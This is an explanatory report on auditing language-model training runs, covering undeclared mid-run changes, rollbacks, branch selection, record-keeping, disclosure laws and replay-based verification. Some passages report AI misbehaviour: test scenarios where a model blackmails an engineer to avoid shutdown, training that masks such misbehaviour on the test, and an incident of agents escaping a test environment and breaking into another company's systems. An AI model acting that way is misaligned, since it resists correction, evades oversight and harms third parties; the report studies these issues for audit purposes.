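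The calculation also assumes that the cuts were independent. If all three came within 20 steps after the same spike, they are closer to one coincidence than to three. To allow for this, the auditor can repeatedly shift all the cuts by the same random number of steps, which preserves the gaps between them, and count how often they all land in windows. For three cuts that close together, this happens almost 4% of the time, rather than the 0.0064% calculated by assuming independence.

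Even a very small probability shows only that the timing is connected, which can happen without feedback. A planned change can cause a spike. Suppose a schedule doubles the batch size at step 30,000, which makes the loss jump, and lowers the learning rate at step 30,100. The learning rate cut falls in the window after a spike, although the team planned both changes months earlier. Hardware can also be a common cause, since a broken machine forces a restart, which may bring both an edited configuration and a new fault. If the program logged the loss only every 500 steps, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the spike or the change came first.

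Rollbacks cause the opposite error. Suppose the loss diverges at step 50,120, and the engineers return to the checkpoint at step 50,000 and cut the learning rate there. The final model's history then contains the cut but no spike, so the test classifies the cut as unrelated to any trouble. More than half of the spikes in the largest K2-Horizon run were on discarded branches like this one. The auditor has to recover the discarded branch and order events by date and time, because the cut has a lower step number than the spike that prompted it.

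A note written at the time of the decision can be stronger evidence than any of these calculations. Marin's account of its 32B run, for example, gives loss spikes as the reason for the tighter clipping threshold and the update filter. Spikes were so frequent that the windows after them could have covered much of the run, and the coincidence test would have had little power. A dated message mentioning a particular spike, sent between the spike and the change, would be hard to explain if the change had been scheduled.

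### Choosing among branches

Developers can also use measurements to steer a run without changing any setting. Suppose they train eight copies of a model with the same learning rate, batch size, data mixture and loss weights. Only the random seeds differ, so the copies see the data in different orders. After 10,000 steps, the developers test all eight, keep the best one, and make eight copies of it with new seeds. They do this ten times.

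The final model's history is 100,000 steps at constant settings. It matches the committed plan exactly, and the coincidence test has no changes to examine. But the procedure is population-based training without the setting changes, and selection by test score still picked one of 8¹⁰ (about a billion) possible paths.

Selecting the best copy also raises the score. If chance makes the scores of the eight copies vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best is on average about 1.4 points above the mean. Some of that gap may be a real difference between the models, which could shrink as training continues. The rest is luck on that particular test and would disappear on a different one.

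The Falcon language models are a mild, openly described case. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Falcon's developers chose a learning rate by continuing whichever run was doing best after warmup. The log of that run alone would show an ordinary schedule from the first step. Sakip and colleagues describe a similar way to choose the batch size during a run. Developers start several short branches from one checkpoint, each with its own batch size and a matching learning rate. After a fixed number of tokens, they select the largest batch size whose loss has stayed close to that of the smaller ones. The main log shows the new batch size but not the comparison that led to it.

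Teams also select among branches when they repeat a stage that went wrong. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) notes that the released model came from the second cooldown. That cooldown reused the first one's learning-rate schedule, so a reader with the full configuration could detect the rejected attempt only from the changes to the data and the shuffle. If the team had only tried another seed and kept the better result, the seed would have been the only difference.

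Fixing every seed in advance would make this kind of selection harder, but rounding differences would still make repeated attempts drift apart. The K2 Team's rollbacks in effect relied on this drift, since training continued from an attempt that survived. A developer could similarly choose which attempt to continue based on test scores.

The total amount of computation is therefore a useful check. Training eight copies throughout uses eight times the computation of the surviving path. Even ten short rounds, with each branch only 1% as long as the run, would add 70%, because each round discards seven copies. A search that large should be visible in the processor-hours, but a small one might not be, because ordinary failures also waste a lot of time. OPT-175B's training job, for example, was running for little more than half the time its cluster was available. Extra computation is a reason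 to ask about discarded branches, but it can't show what the developers did with them.

### Forecasting the final loss

Developers can also commit to a result instead of a list of settings. In spring 2026, Marin launched a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. The team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training started, as Percy Liang (2026) describes in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. According to the summary accompanying Liang's post, the run beat the forecast.

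Marin had made a similar forecast for Delphi, a suite of models of many sizes trained with one recipe. According to Marin's description of one of the smaller models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team used the small models to predict the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. The prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss and needed 300 times less computation than the full run.

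These forecasts make it harder for a team to adjust its expectations afterwards, but they cover only the final loss, so they are of little use for checking what happened during the run. At a loss of 2.252, an error of 0.2% is about 0.0045. Even with forecasts this accurate, an undeclared change would have to move the final loss by more than that to stand out, and many changes wouldn't. The effects of a different batch size or learning rate tend to fade after training returns to the old value, so a team could change these settings for thousands of steps in the middle of a run and still finish near the forecast loss.

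Beating the forecast is ambiguous too, because the forecast may have been cautious or somebody may have improved the recipe during the run. A public target also gives the team a reason to intervene. If, with a tenth of the run left, the loss seems likely to end at 2.27, the team could lengthen the cooldown to try to meet the forecast. Committing to the settings together with the predicted loss would remove much of this ambiguity.

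A missed forecast is also weak evidence of a change, because the stated uncertainty is often too small. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* tested standard 95% intervals in a simulation with data like those from a well-known family of language models. At scales beyond those used to fit the law, the intervals contained all the actual losses only 61% of the time. Some of this shortfall may come from requiring every interval to hold at once, since three independent 95% intervals would all hold about 86% of the time. But an auditor who treated every miss as a sign of interference would still accuse many developers who had followed their plans.

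### Comparing the whole curve

A prediction of the whole loss curve can reveal when something happened. Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, divide the loss at each point by the final loss:

normalized loss at x = L(x · T) / L(T)

Here x is the fraction of the run completed and T is the total number of steps. For the models in their Celerity family, which have between 300 million and 3.9 billion parameters, the normalized curves nearly coincide. The researchers call this collapse. It happens when the models share the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter, and the same value of

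τ = B / (η · w · D)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η is the peak learning rate, w is the strength of weight decay and D is the total number of training tokens. Roughly speaking, τ is the fraction of the run over which the weights average past updates.

The final loss, L(T), isn't known during a run, so the team chooses the value that best aligns the new run's curve from 25% to 50% of training with the curve of a small model that has already finished. After that, any gap between the two curves is a warning.

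This method exposed a fault in the training of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The ordinary loss curve, even after smoothing, started to rise only after 90% of the run. Comparing it with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had begun to go wrong at about 60%, when the job restarted under a new allocation of computing time. The team tested different batch sizes and traced the problem to the code that computed the loss, which gave wrong results only when each processor handled certain numbers of examples at once. Without knowing that the problem started earlier, they might have investigated repetitive data near the end of the run instead.

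An outsider with both curves could have found the same date. Neither the curves nor the timing would have been enough to identify the cause, since a new learning rate, different data or a software fault can all bend a curve. The outsider would also have needed the curve from the faulty run. The team corrected the code and restarted from before the problem began, and the new curve followed the small model's closely, so the repaired run's history contains no trace of the fault.

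Some changes might not alter the curve's shape at all. In experiments with a 610-million-parameter model, Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size, and the curves had very similar shapes whenever τ was the same. Doubling the batch size and the learning rate together leaves τ unchanged, so if a team did this partway through a run, the curve might show little sign of it. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments compared whole runs with different settings, not changes during a run. Marin's approach of tripling the batch size and raising the learning rate by a factor of √3 would multiply τ by about 1.7 and should be easier to see. A change in the 25–50% stretch could also distort the alignment.

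False alarms can also occur. Among the Celerity models trained on 234 tokens per parameter, the larger ones departed from the common curve late in training. They had improved more than expected on their training data, while their loss on held-out text stayed close to its projection. An auditor could identify this false alarm by checking the held-out losses, but only with access to them.

The biggest practical obstacle is that few developers train their models this way. For example, the curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't coincide, because both τ and tokens per parameter differ between sizes. An outsider can use this test only if the developer has also trained a smaller model with a matching recipe and published its curve.

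### When a test steers the training

Whether a change was planned or reactive affects how much we can learn about the finished model from its test scores. A test is most informative when nothing in the training depended on its result. If engineers lower the learning rate whenever a benchmark stops improving, or keep the branch with the best score, the final score partly reflects their efforts to raise it.

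A test loses only some of its reliability if it influenced just a few decisions during the run. Suppose it influenced three yes-or-no decisions, so the run could have produced any of eight models. If each model has a 1% chance of a misleadingly good score, the chance that at least one of them does is at most 8%. After ten decisions there are 1,024 possible models, and the same bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no assurance. An auditor therefore benefits from knowing how many decisions a test influenced, even without knowing what they were.

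Training directly on material that resembles the test is much worse, because it passes far more information about the test to the model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic. Their test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model behaved well:

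| Training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None of these scenarios | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, almost three times as much | About 1% |

Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, although someone who saw only these figures would conclude that the problem was nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

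The researchers had more success with conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test, and the resulting model also did better on a separate assessment. The separate assessment is more persuasive because the researchers had already used test scores to guide their choices among many datasets. This concern applies even though the conversations looked quite different from the test.

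These experiments changed the training data, and a cut in the learning rate would be very unlikely to teach a model to recognise a particular test. They show how much a score can diverge from the quality it is supposed to measure, but they don't show how much it usually diverges after a mid-run change. Still, the question of whether a score reflects the intended quality applies to any test that developers watch during training.

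Whether test results could have influenced the settings depends on how the team made its changes. If the schedule was fixed in advance, no test result from the run can affect the settings, although results from earlier trials may have shaped the schedule, and the team can still choose among finished runs. If the changes followed a feedback rule, an auditor can read the rule to see which measurements it uses. COPUS uses gradient noise and hardware speed, not benchmark scores. A plateau rule usually uses the loss on held-out text, which is then no longer fully held out. If people made the changes at their own discretion, any result they saw may have influenced them. *Gaperon*'s engineers lowered the learning rate because test scores had flattened, so those scores are weaker evidence about the final model than scores on tests that nobody looked at until the end.

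Developers have good reasons to test a model during training. Anthropic first assessed alignment during training with the Claude 4 model family, and found several problems it could then work on. But after a team acts on a test's results, it needs a different test to find out whether the fix worked. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the dilemmas used to test for blackmail, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero, so later models could not score much better on that test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training scenarios.

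## What developers record and what they must disclose

An auditor depends on what the developers recorded at the time to find out which test results influenced a run, or whether a learning-rate cut followed a loss spike. Training programs usually save losses and settings automatically, but they don't save the reasons for a change. The saved settings also sometimes differ from the ones the program used.

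### One change, fully recorded

A complete record of a mid-run change needs about ten pieces of information. The table lists them for the change at about step 56,400 of Marin's 32B run, when the engineers tightened gradient clipping to stop loss spikes. The last column shows whether Marin's retrospective on the run includes each piece.

| Field | Entry | In the retrospective? |
|---|---|---|
| Step and time | About step 56,400, date unknown | Step only |
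| Old and new value | Maximum gradient norm of 1.0, then 0.2 | Yes |
| Code version | Unknown | No |
| Setting actually in force | Presumably 0.2 | No |
| Measurements seen | Spikes usually followed large gradient norms, and typical norms were about 0.2 | Yes |
| Alternatives considered | Possibly the update filter and the skip rule, which the team also added | Partly |
| Who decided | Unknown | No |
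| Expected effect | Large gradients would no longer destabilise training | Yes |
| Result | The spikes continued | Yes |
| Discarded branch | None mentioned | Unclear |

The retrospective fully covers four of the ten fields, which is good for an account written after the run. It links to a public discussion of the change and to the run's logs, so an auditor could probably recover the date. The auditor may also be able to recover the code version, since the Google Open Source Blog reports that Marin's software logs code versions along with hyperparameters, datasets and metrics.

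It is harder to tell who made the decision. Over the summer of 2025, one researcher kept the 32B run going on most days, with advice from a few PhD students. That leaves few candidates, but it doesn't show who chose 0.2 or whether anyone argued for a different number. The engineers' description of the effect they expected is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they gave it after they knew the change had failed.

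Software can fill in about half of these fields automatically (the time, values, code version and measurements). A person or an AI agent has to supply the alternatives and the expected effect, and somebody has to add the result later. This takes a few minutes per change, which is little time compared with a run that occupies hundreds of processors for weeks.

Developers don't need an entry like this for every change an automatic rule makes. One entry for the rule is enough, plus another whenever somebody switches it on or off or edits a threshold. Marin's retrospective does this well for the update filter, giving the step at which the engineers added it (72,233). For the rule that skipped bad steps, it records that the team switched the rule on during the run but doesn't give the step, so a reader can't tell which updates the rule could have affected.

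Each entry also needs the name of the branch, because step numbers repeat after a rollback. In the largest K2-Horizon run, training resumed ten times from step 199,500, so "the learning rate at step 199,520" could refer to several different steps.

### The value the program actually used

It is easy to be mistaken about which setting is in effect. In an account published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, a developer describes leaving an AI agent to improve a small model overnight, using Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch method. The agent edited one file of training code and saved each version in Git, a system that stores the history of a project's files. It then trained the model for five minutes and kept the edit if the validation loss had improved. Of 40 experiments, it kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed.

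The machine was also running a linter, a program that checks code for errors and bad style and can rewrite it automatically. Each time the agent saved the file, the linter changed one of the learning rates from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent set the value to 0.5, saved that version in Git and started the experiment, but the program trained with 0.3. The agent checked only the differences that Git reported, not the file that the program ran. Nothing crashed, and the results looked plausible. The developer started reading the logs only after experiments 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping.

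The developer estimates that roughly four hours of computing were lost. That seems high, since 40 five-minute experiments take only 3 hours and 20 minutes, though start-up time and waiting for the agent would add to this. The damage to the record may matter more, because anyone who reran an affected version from the Git history would train with a learning rate of 0.5 and could get a different result from the one in the log. The agent had also been comparing new experiments with earlier ones, some of which may have used the other learning rate.

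These changes happened between short runs, but the same thing could happen when engineers edit a configuration file and restart a long run. The developer plans to check the file before every experiment, which takes three lines of code. The launch program can compute a fingerprint of the file it is about to run and compare it with the saved version's fingerprint.

That check would have caught the linter, but it can't catch a setting that the code ignores. A GitHub user reported that the maximum gradient norm in one training program had no effect. The user set it to 0.000000001, which should have almost stopped the model from learning, but the evaluation loss didn't change. Inside the program, the clipping value was 0, which turned clipping off. The configuration file, the Git history and the file's fingerprint would all have matched, yet they would have recorded a limit that training never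 applied. Similarly, a bug had switched off Trinity Large's z-loss.

The best evidence is therefore a measurement of the setting's effect. With a clipping threshold of 0.2, a gradient of norm 0.5 should have a norm of 0.2 after clipping. If the program logs both numbers, a reader can confirm that clipping was active at every large gradient and find the threshold without consulting the configuration. Many logs contain only the norm before clipping. For example, the K2 Team plots only these norms for its largest model, so a reader can see when clipping should have acted but can't confirm that it did.

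The code version can also mislead, because a training program relies on other people's software. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes how engineers maintain their own copy of a public training library. They merged updates from the original 46 times in seven weeks, and any of those updates could have changed the random numbers the program uses. After each merge, they train for 50 steps and check that the loss, gradient norm and peak memory use exactly match an earlier run. They also recommend recording the exact versions of the code, the tokenizer, the list of data files and the weights. A data file can contain different text under the same name if somebody downloads the web pages again.

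### OPT-175B's logbook

Meta released its notes on OPT-175B in May 2022, along with the training code and a set of smaller models trained on the same data. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) describes the notes as including "the full logbook detailing the day-to-day training process".

A daily logbook records what the engineers believed before they knew how a change would turn out. This matters for a run like OPT-175B, in which engineers departed from the planned learning rate many times without a written rule. But a logbook contains only what somebody noticed. If an engineer switches off a filter by accident, as happened in Marin's 32B run, the logbook probably won't mention it. An auditor would also have to read the whole logbook, because a program can't easily turn prose into a list of settings.

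Outsiders also had little to check the logbook against. Meta gave approved researchers access to the finished 175-billion-parameter model, but its announcement doesn't mention checkpoints from earlier in the run. So someone who reads that the engineers lowered the learning rate can't look up the value in the saved optimizer state.

### Marin's issues and run reports

Marin's record is spread over several places. Many experiments have a discussion page on GitHub, a report with charts of the run, and a one-line conclusion in a public list. For z-loss, Marin wrote that it "seems not harmful. We'll use it."

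Several accounts of the same event are useful because each contains details the others omit. For example, the Marin run report on the spikes mentions that the engineers kept the optimizer state when they added QK-Norm, which anyone trying to repeat the switch would need to know.

But the accounts don't always agree. Google Open Source Blog says work on the 32B model started in June 2025, but Marin's *Tootsie 32B*, a run report last edited on 12 May, describes the run as already in progress. That report also says the batch had shrunk from 32Mi to 24Mi tokens (1Mi is 1,048,576), but according to the retrospective, the only reduction was from 32Mi to 30Mi, when the team went from four groups of processors to three.

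The smaller figure, 24Mi tokens, may well be correct for part of the run. Three groups would handle exactly that many if each kept its old workload. The team could have used that batch size briefly before raising it to 30Mi, then left the intermediate step out of the retrospective. The retrospective's total of 2.679 trillion tokens for the first 80,000 steps matches its batch schedule, but this doesn't confirm the schedule if the engineers calculated the total from it. The run's log records a running token count, so a reader could find the true batch size by subtracting one step's count from the next.

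Outsiders can't see everything in Marin's reports either. Marin's *Tootsie 8B Main Phase ("original-ocelot")* covers the part of the 8B run that followed the move to a larger cluster. It records that the team discarded this run's cooldown and used only the checkpoint from about 3.75 trillion tokens. But the charts under the heading "Lineage Runs", which should show the runs that this one came from, belong to a private project and don't appear. This was probably an oversight, since Marin publishes so much else, but it shows that the public can't always read the material a public report links to.

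The main thing missing is a single chronological list of changes. To reconstruct one, a reader has to combine the retrospective, the discussion pages, the run reports and the code, and decide which to believe when they differ.

### K2-Horizon's logs and checkpoints

The *K2-Horizon* release has the most systematic numbers of the three projects. The K2 Team published training logs from 58 runs and 380 checkpoints for its six models, 21.6 terabytes of training data, and the code. Auditors would also find it useful that *K2-Horizon* treats automatic restarts after hardware faults as routine and reserves the word "interventions" for deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code.

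A list of those interventions with reasons would be close to a complete change record, but the team's account of the training runs doesn't include one. It counts rollbacks instead:

| Model | Rollbacks in pretraining | Longest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B | 40 | 4,217 |

The longest rollback of the 7B model discarded training on about 441 billion tokens, roughly three times as many as the longest rollback of the 375B model. The account doesn't include the reason. A loss spike is the obvious guess, but the engineers might also have found a fault in the data or the code, which would matter much more for understanding the final model.

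The published checkpoints are also far apart. The team deleted most of its older checkpoints to save space and released 68 for the 375B model. Even if all 68 came from the 450,000 steps of pretraining, they would be about 6,600 steps apart on average, so the model's longest rollback could fit between two of them. Outsiders can still find such a rollback in the logs, but they usually can't check a change by examining the weights from just before and after it.

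A short note written at the time of a change is more useful for explaining it than many more checkpoints would be, though checkpoints are better for checking a value. OPT-175B's record is strong on notes, and K2-Horizon's is strong on data. Marin provides a good deal of both, but readers have to assemble them.

### What closed laboratories publish

The companies with the most capable models publish much less than these three projects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Part of that drop may come from changes in the scoring, because the researchers replaced many indicators and made several old ones stricter.

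IBM scored 95, the highest in the three years of the index. Google scored 41, OpenAI scored 35, and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's score as 46 in one place and 43 in another, but 46 fits their averages better. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the scores are for models such as Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5. All of these companies have released newer models since.

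The index doesn't measure whether a company publishes its mid-run changes. Three of the indicators concern training methods:

- whether the company discloses all the stages of development
- whether it describes the objective of each stage
- whether it releases code that lets others train and run the model

Another indicator covers change logs, but it belongs to a group about releases and versions, so it seems to refer to updates to a published model. IBM could therefore score 95 without disclosing any rollbacks, and a company that published its whole training log would gain few points.

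Two of the indicators could still help an auditor who suspects that a company discarded branches. One covers the computation used in the final training run, and the other covers the total, including experiments. If a company reported 100 units for the final run and 130 in total, its experiments and abandoned attempts used at most 30 units combined. That limit holds only if the company didn't count discarded branches in the final run, so the definition of the final run would have to be explicit.

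Many companies withhold more basic facts than changes to training settings. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists six, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, that earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. A company that won't reveal how many parameters its model has is very unlikely to reveal when it tightened gradient clipping. DeepSeek and Alibaba release model weights but scored only 32 and 26 on the index, so releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness about training.

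Pressure from researchers doesn't seem to be enough to change this. In 2024, 74% of the companies the index team contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, but only 30% did in 2025. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure in several of the weakest areas, so the legal requirements matter more.

### The EU's documentation duties

The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the required contents. The entry closest to a record of changes is a description of the design of the training process, including the methods, the "key design choices" and the reasons and assumptions behind them. Other entries cover the training data, the amount of computation and the training time.

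The annex doesn't require a history of changes, though a large change could still count as a key design choice. If Marin's 32B model fell under this duty, its documentation would almost certainly have to mention QK-Norm, because it is part of the finished architecture. The documentation might not have to mention that the engineers added QK-Norm at step 80,000, after other remedies had failed. The tightened clipping threshold would be even easier to leave out, although it applied for most of the run.

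The general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, includes a form for the information the annex requires. One field is for the main stages of training, and another is for how and why the developers made the key design choices. The form's sample answer describes a whole training process in a few sentences, covering random starting weights, the Adam optimizer, a first stage of predicting the next word and a second stage based on human preferences. A company could give a similar answer whether it had rolled back the run forty times or not at all.

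Companies that sign the code also agree to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years and to protect it from unintended alteration. These rules are useful, but they preserve only the history of the document, so a change to the training settings that is missing from the first version can be missing from all the later ones too.

This documentation isn't public, but developers must give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. The Commission can also demand further information it needs to check compliance, which could include training logs if the developer kept them. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duty unless their model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

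The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. When Wan and colleagues finished their index, seven of the 13 companies in it had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and xAI had signed part of it. The other five, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not signed any of it. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act but must show in some other way that they meet them.

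The Act does require one public document, a summary of the data used for training. Compliance was poor at first. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that, in March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. Four of the five summaries it reviewed were good enough, including Hugging Face's for SmolLM, so small teams can produce an adequate summary. But a summary of sources doesn't show when the mixture changed. It would show a difference between Marin's two cooldowns, Bison and Mantis, because they used different mathematics data, but it would not show the repaired shuffle.

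### State laws in the United States

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and the results of risk assessments. The law doesn't require a log of the training run.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law defines these incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. A diverged run or a faulty grader would not normally qualify, however much it changed the model.

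If a large developer makes a material change to its published framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A similar rule for training changes would be easy to write, but legislators would have to decide which changes are material, since a single run can include billions of automatic adjustments.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that the act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

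| | Does it require a history of mid-run changes? | Who sees the information it does require? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | No, although a major change may count as a key design choice | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Since August 2025 for new models |
| EU code's documentation form | No, but it asks for the reasons behind key choices | The same authorities | Since August 2025, for companies that signed |
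| California SB 53 | No | The public, and the state for incident reports | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The public, and the state for incident reports | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently not | The public and the state, with independent auditors from 2028 | From January 2027 |

The Illinois audits could bring outsiders closer to training records than the other state laws do, depending on what the auditors examine. If they compare a developer's conduct with its published framework, they will need the training log only where the framework contains a promise about training. For example, if a developer promised to test a model for dangerous abilities at fixed points during the run, the auditors would need the dates of the tests and of any rollbacks, because a test of a discarded branch would reveal little about the released model.

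The auditors' access matters as much as the subject of the audit. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that both sides had agreed on in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An auditor working under similar conditions might never see a training log.

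Goyal and colleagues measured how three factors affect an audit: access to a model's internal signals, the number of queries, and the auditor's computing power. One task was to detect when a developer had swapped a small model's real answer for its answer to a different question. Access to internal signals made the biggest difference in that task, which suggests that auditors shouldn't rely only on outputs the developer gives them. The researchers didn't test whether training logs help, but they suggest studying documentation and logs next.

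SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, and the EU code requires them to keep the documentation form for ten. Neither rule covers checkpoints or training logs. A developer that trains a model in 2027 and deletes most of its checkpoints to save space, as the K2 Team did, could comply with both rules and still leave an auditor very little to recompute in 2028.

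## Checking a run by replaying it or by cryptographic proof

If a developer has kept its checkpoints, an auditor can test the log by loading the state saved before a step, running the step again and comparing the result with the record. Replaying every step would take about as much compute as training the model a second time, so auditors usually replay a sample. The developer must not be able to guess which steps they will pick, or it could follow the declared settings only on those steps.

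### Sealing the record before choosing the steps

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, designed a procedure for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model:

1. The client and the company agree on the settings, the starting weights and the data, and publish fingerprints of them.
2. During training, the company records every step, including the batch, the loss, the learning rate and the size of the update. It saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
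3. After the last step, it seals the run by handing over one fingerprint that depends on all the records.
4. Only then does a public source of random numbers determine which steps the auditor will check.
5. The company hands over the checkpoints and batches for those steps, and the auditor replays them and compares the results with the records.

The fingerprints come from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string. For step i the company computes

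cᵢ = hash(recordᵢ, saltᵢ)

where the salt is a random number that stops outsiders from guessing the record by trial and error. Each record also links to the previous fingerprint. If someone later edits the learning rate recorded at step 50, the fingerprints from step 50 onwards no longer match, and neither does the seal.

A company can seal a false record as easily as a true one, so an auditor still has to test the record by replaying steps. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor's program drew ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven it checked, then rejected step 35, where the record gave an update size of zero and the replay gave 0.085. The program stopped there. Its eight checks required replaying 34 steps and took about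 145 seconds, or 40% of the 363 seconds that the training took. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults.

### What a replay needs

A model's weights are not enough to replay a step. In *ReplayAudit*, a checkpoint also has to contain:

- Adam's running averages of the gradients and squared gradients, and its step counter
- the position in the learning-rate schedule
- the state of the random number generators
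- the place in the training data

Recording a run's place in the training data can take more than a single number. For OPEN-1B, which Gensyn trained so that outsiders can replay the run, Donaghy and colleagues save how many documents the program has taken from each source, how many passes it has made through each source, the state of the generator that picks the next source, and any leftover text that did not fill a training window.

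Automatic rules add to this list because many of them, like plateau rules, depend on values from earlier steps. Marin's skip rule needs the last 128 update norms, and DeepSeek's balancing rule needs the bias of every expert. A replay without these values could perfectly reproduce a run with a fixed schedule but fail to reproduce one with feedback.

The sealed records also have to include the batches and a fingerprint of the settings. When Xia and colleagues left out the fingerprint, a company could swap the base model unnoticed, and when they left out the batches, it could train on undeclared data.

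### Why the same step can give different numbers

Computers round after nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but they add enormous numbers of values at every step and group them differently depending on the type and number of processors.

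Donaghy and colleagues describe several other causes:

- Some processors calculate a × b + c with one rounding, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition.
- Apple's graphics processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.
- Different processors produce different random numbers from the same seed.
- To divide by 6, some programs multiply by a rounded value of 1/6, which can change the last digit.

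Many training programs have a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. Bitwise reproducibility also requires an identical result on other hardware.

*ReplayAudit* uses deterministic settings and requires the auditor to have the same type of processor and the same software as the original run. Under those conditions, all 2,100 replayed steps matched bit for bit, in tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 13% to 50% longer than usual, depending on the length of the texts. Almost all of the extra time came from the deterministic calculations, and the fingerprints and checkpoints added less than 1%.

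### OPEN-1B

OPEN-1B, which Gensyn released in September 2026, is bitwise reproducible. Gensyn rewrote the basic operations so that every processor adds numbers in the same order and rounds at the same points. The program computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, so the number does not depend on which processor uses it. The order of the data does not depend on the cluster's size either.

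The model has 1.61 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 NVIDIA H100 processors. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a fingerprint of each step that covers the batches, weights, gradients and optimizer state. The run consists of seven restarted segments. After each restart, the program repeated some steps of the previous segment, and the team checked that the fingerprints matched.

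This reproducibility is expensive:

| Version, on six machines | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized PyTorch, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | – |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 129,100 | 8.8 times |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, with a fingerprint of every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |

Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown at about five times relative to optimized PyTorch, which matches the third row. The released run also computed fingerprints, which took about six seconds per step, so its slowdown was closer to the 6.7 in the last row. The team expects to remove most of that extra time by computing fingerprints on the graphics processors. The 8-bit arithmetic reduced the slowdown, but the model's final training loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit version. The slowdown also limited the amount of training. OPEN-1B was trained on a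 tenth as much text as a comparable OLMo 2 model and scored 25.4 on average, compared with 31.9.

Anyone with a suitable computer can replay a step. At the speed one of Gensyn's machines reached, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run. To check step 43,737, an auditor would start from the checkpoint at step 43,700 and replay 37 steps, which would take about nine hours. Gensyn's solution is to split the work among many people. If 810 people with one H100 each replayed a different stretch between checkpoints, most would finish in about 25 hours. The last 40 or so stretches would take about two days because their batches are twice as large.

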